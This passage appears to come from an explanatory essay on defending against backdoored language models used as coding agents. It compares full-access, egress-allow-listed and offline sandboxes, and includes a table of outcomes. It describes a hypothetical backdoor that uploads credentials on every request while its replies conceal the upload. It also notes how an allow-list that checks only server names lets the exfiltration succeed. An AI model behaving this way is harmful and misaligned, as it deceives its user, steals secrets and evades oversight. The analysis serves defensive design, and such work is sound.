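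Matsuoka concludes that hidden compromise is hard to rule out but straightforward to constrain. He does not count a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor, and he recommends designing systems so that nobody has to trust the model. Even a clean model would need the same limits, because a dormant instruction can also enter through an agent's memory or an add-on.

The first half of his conclusion fits the poor record of scanners and retraining, but "straightforward" is more optimistic. A rule that blocks a server may be simple to write, but the OpenClaw survey suggests that few people turn such rules on, and OpenAI's failure shows that even experts can get them wrong. Matsuoka acknowledges that his argument depends on every action passing through the controls. It also covers only leaks and destructive actions, so it doesn't settle what to do about flawed code.

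He adds a backup that the agent's credentials can't change or delete, which a sandbox alone doesn't provide. The backup matters because a payload can destroy files without a network connection.

### One backdoor in three settings

Suppose a freelance programmer helps maintain an online shop using a downloaded model with a backdoor like SilentCall's. From 1 January, each time the model gets a request, it also issues a command that uploads any credentials it can find to the attacker's storage bucket. The programmer gives it 30 requests a day and reads only its replies, which never mention the upload.

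With full access, the agent runs under the programmer's account, as in OpenClaw's default set-up. The first request on 1 January sends out the cloud access key and any other passwords the command can read. The attacker can then copy the shop's customer records, run up a large cloud bill or change the website. The agent still does its work, so the programmer may learn of the theft only from the bill or a customer's complaint. The programmer then has to replace every credential on the machine.

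The agent works in a container that holds the project folder and one short-lived key, which can only change the shop's code repository. An egress allow-list lets it connect only to the site that hosts the code and a site for software packages. The sandbox blocks the upload because the attacker's bucket is not on the list, and the network log shows about 30 failed attempts by the end of the day. The programmer reads the log and discovers the backdoor without losing any credentials, much as Cohere noticed Qwen's blocked upload.

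This result depends on what the list allows. If the shop keeps its pictures with the same storage company as the attacker, the programmer might allow that company's whole address. The upload would then succeed, and the attacker would get the repository key and could change the shop's code until the key expired. Allowing only the shop's own bucket would prevent this, but many simple filters check only the server's name. A monitor like the one tested on SilentCall could provide a second check by comparing the upload with the programmer's request.

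In the offline setting, the container has no network and no secrets, only a copy of the project with invented customer data. The upload command fails and would have had no credentials to send anyway. A different payload could still delete or corrupt the copy, so the programmer keeps the original elsewhere. This setup is less convenient because the programmer has to install packages in advance, look things up for the agent and publish the finished code by hand.

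| | Full access | Egress allow-list | Offline, no secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials lost | All that the account can read | None, or one limited key if the list is too broad | None |
| Other damage a payload could do | Any file, and any service the keys open | The project folder and its repository | The working copy |
| First likely sign | A bill or complaint | Blocked uploads in the network log | Failed commands in the tool log |
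| What the agent can't do | Almost nothing | Use a new service until the programmer adds it | Install packages, search the web or publish code |

None of the three settings would stop the model from hiding a flaw in the finished program. On the shop's server, that program has the internet connection and the real customer data that the offline agent never had.
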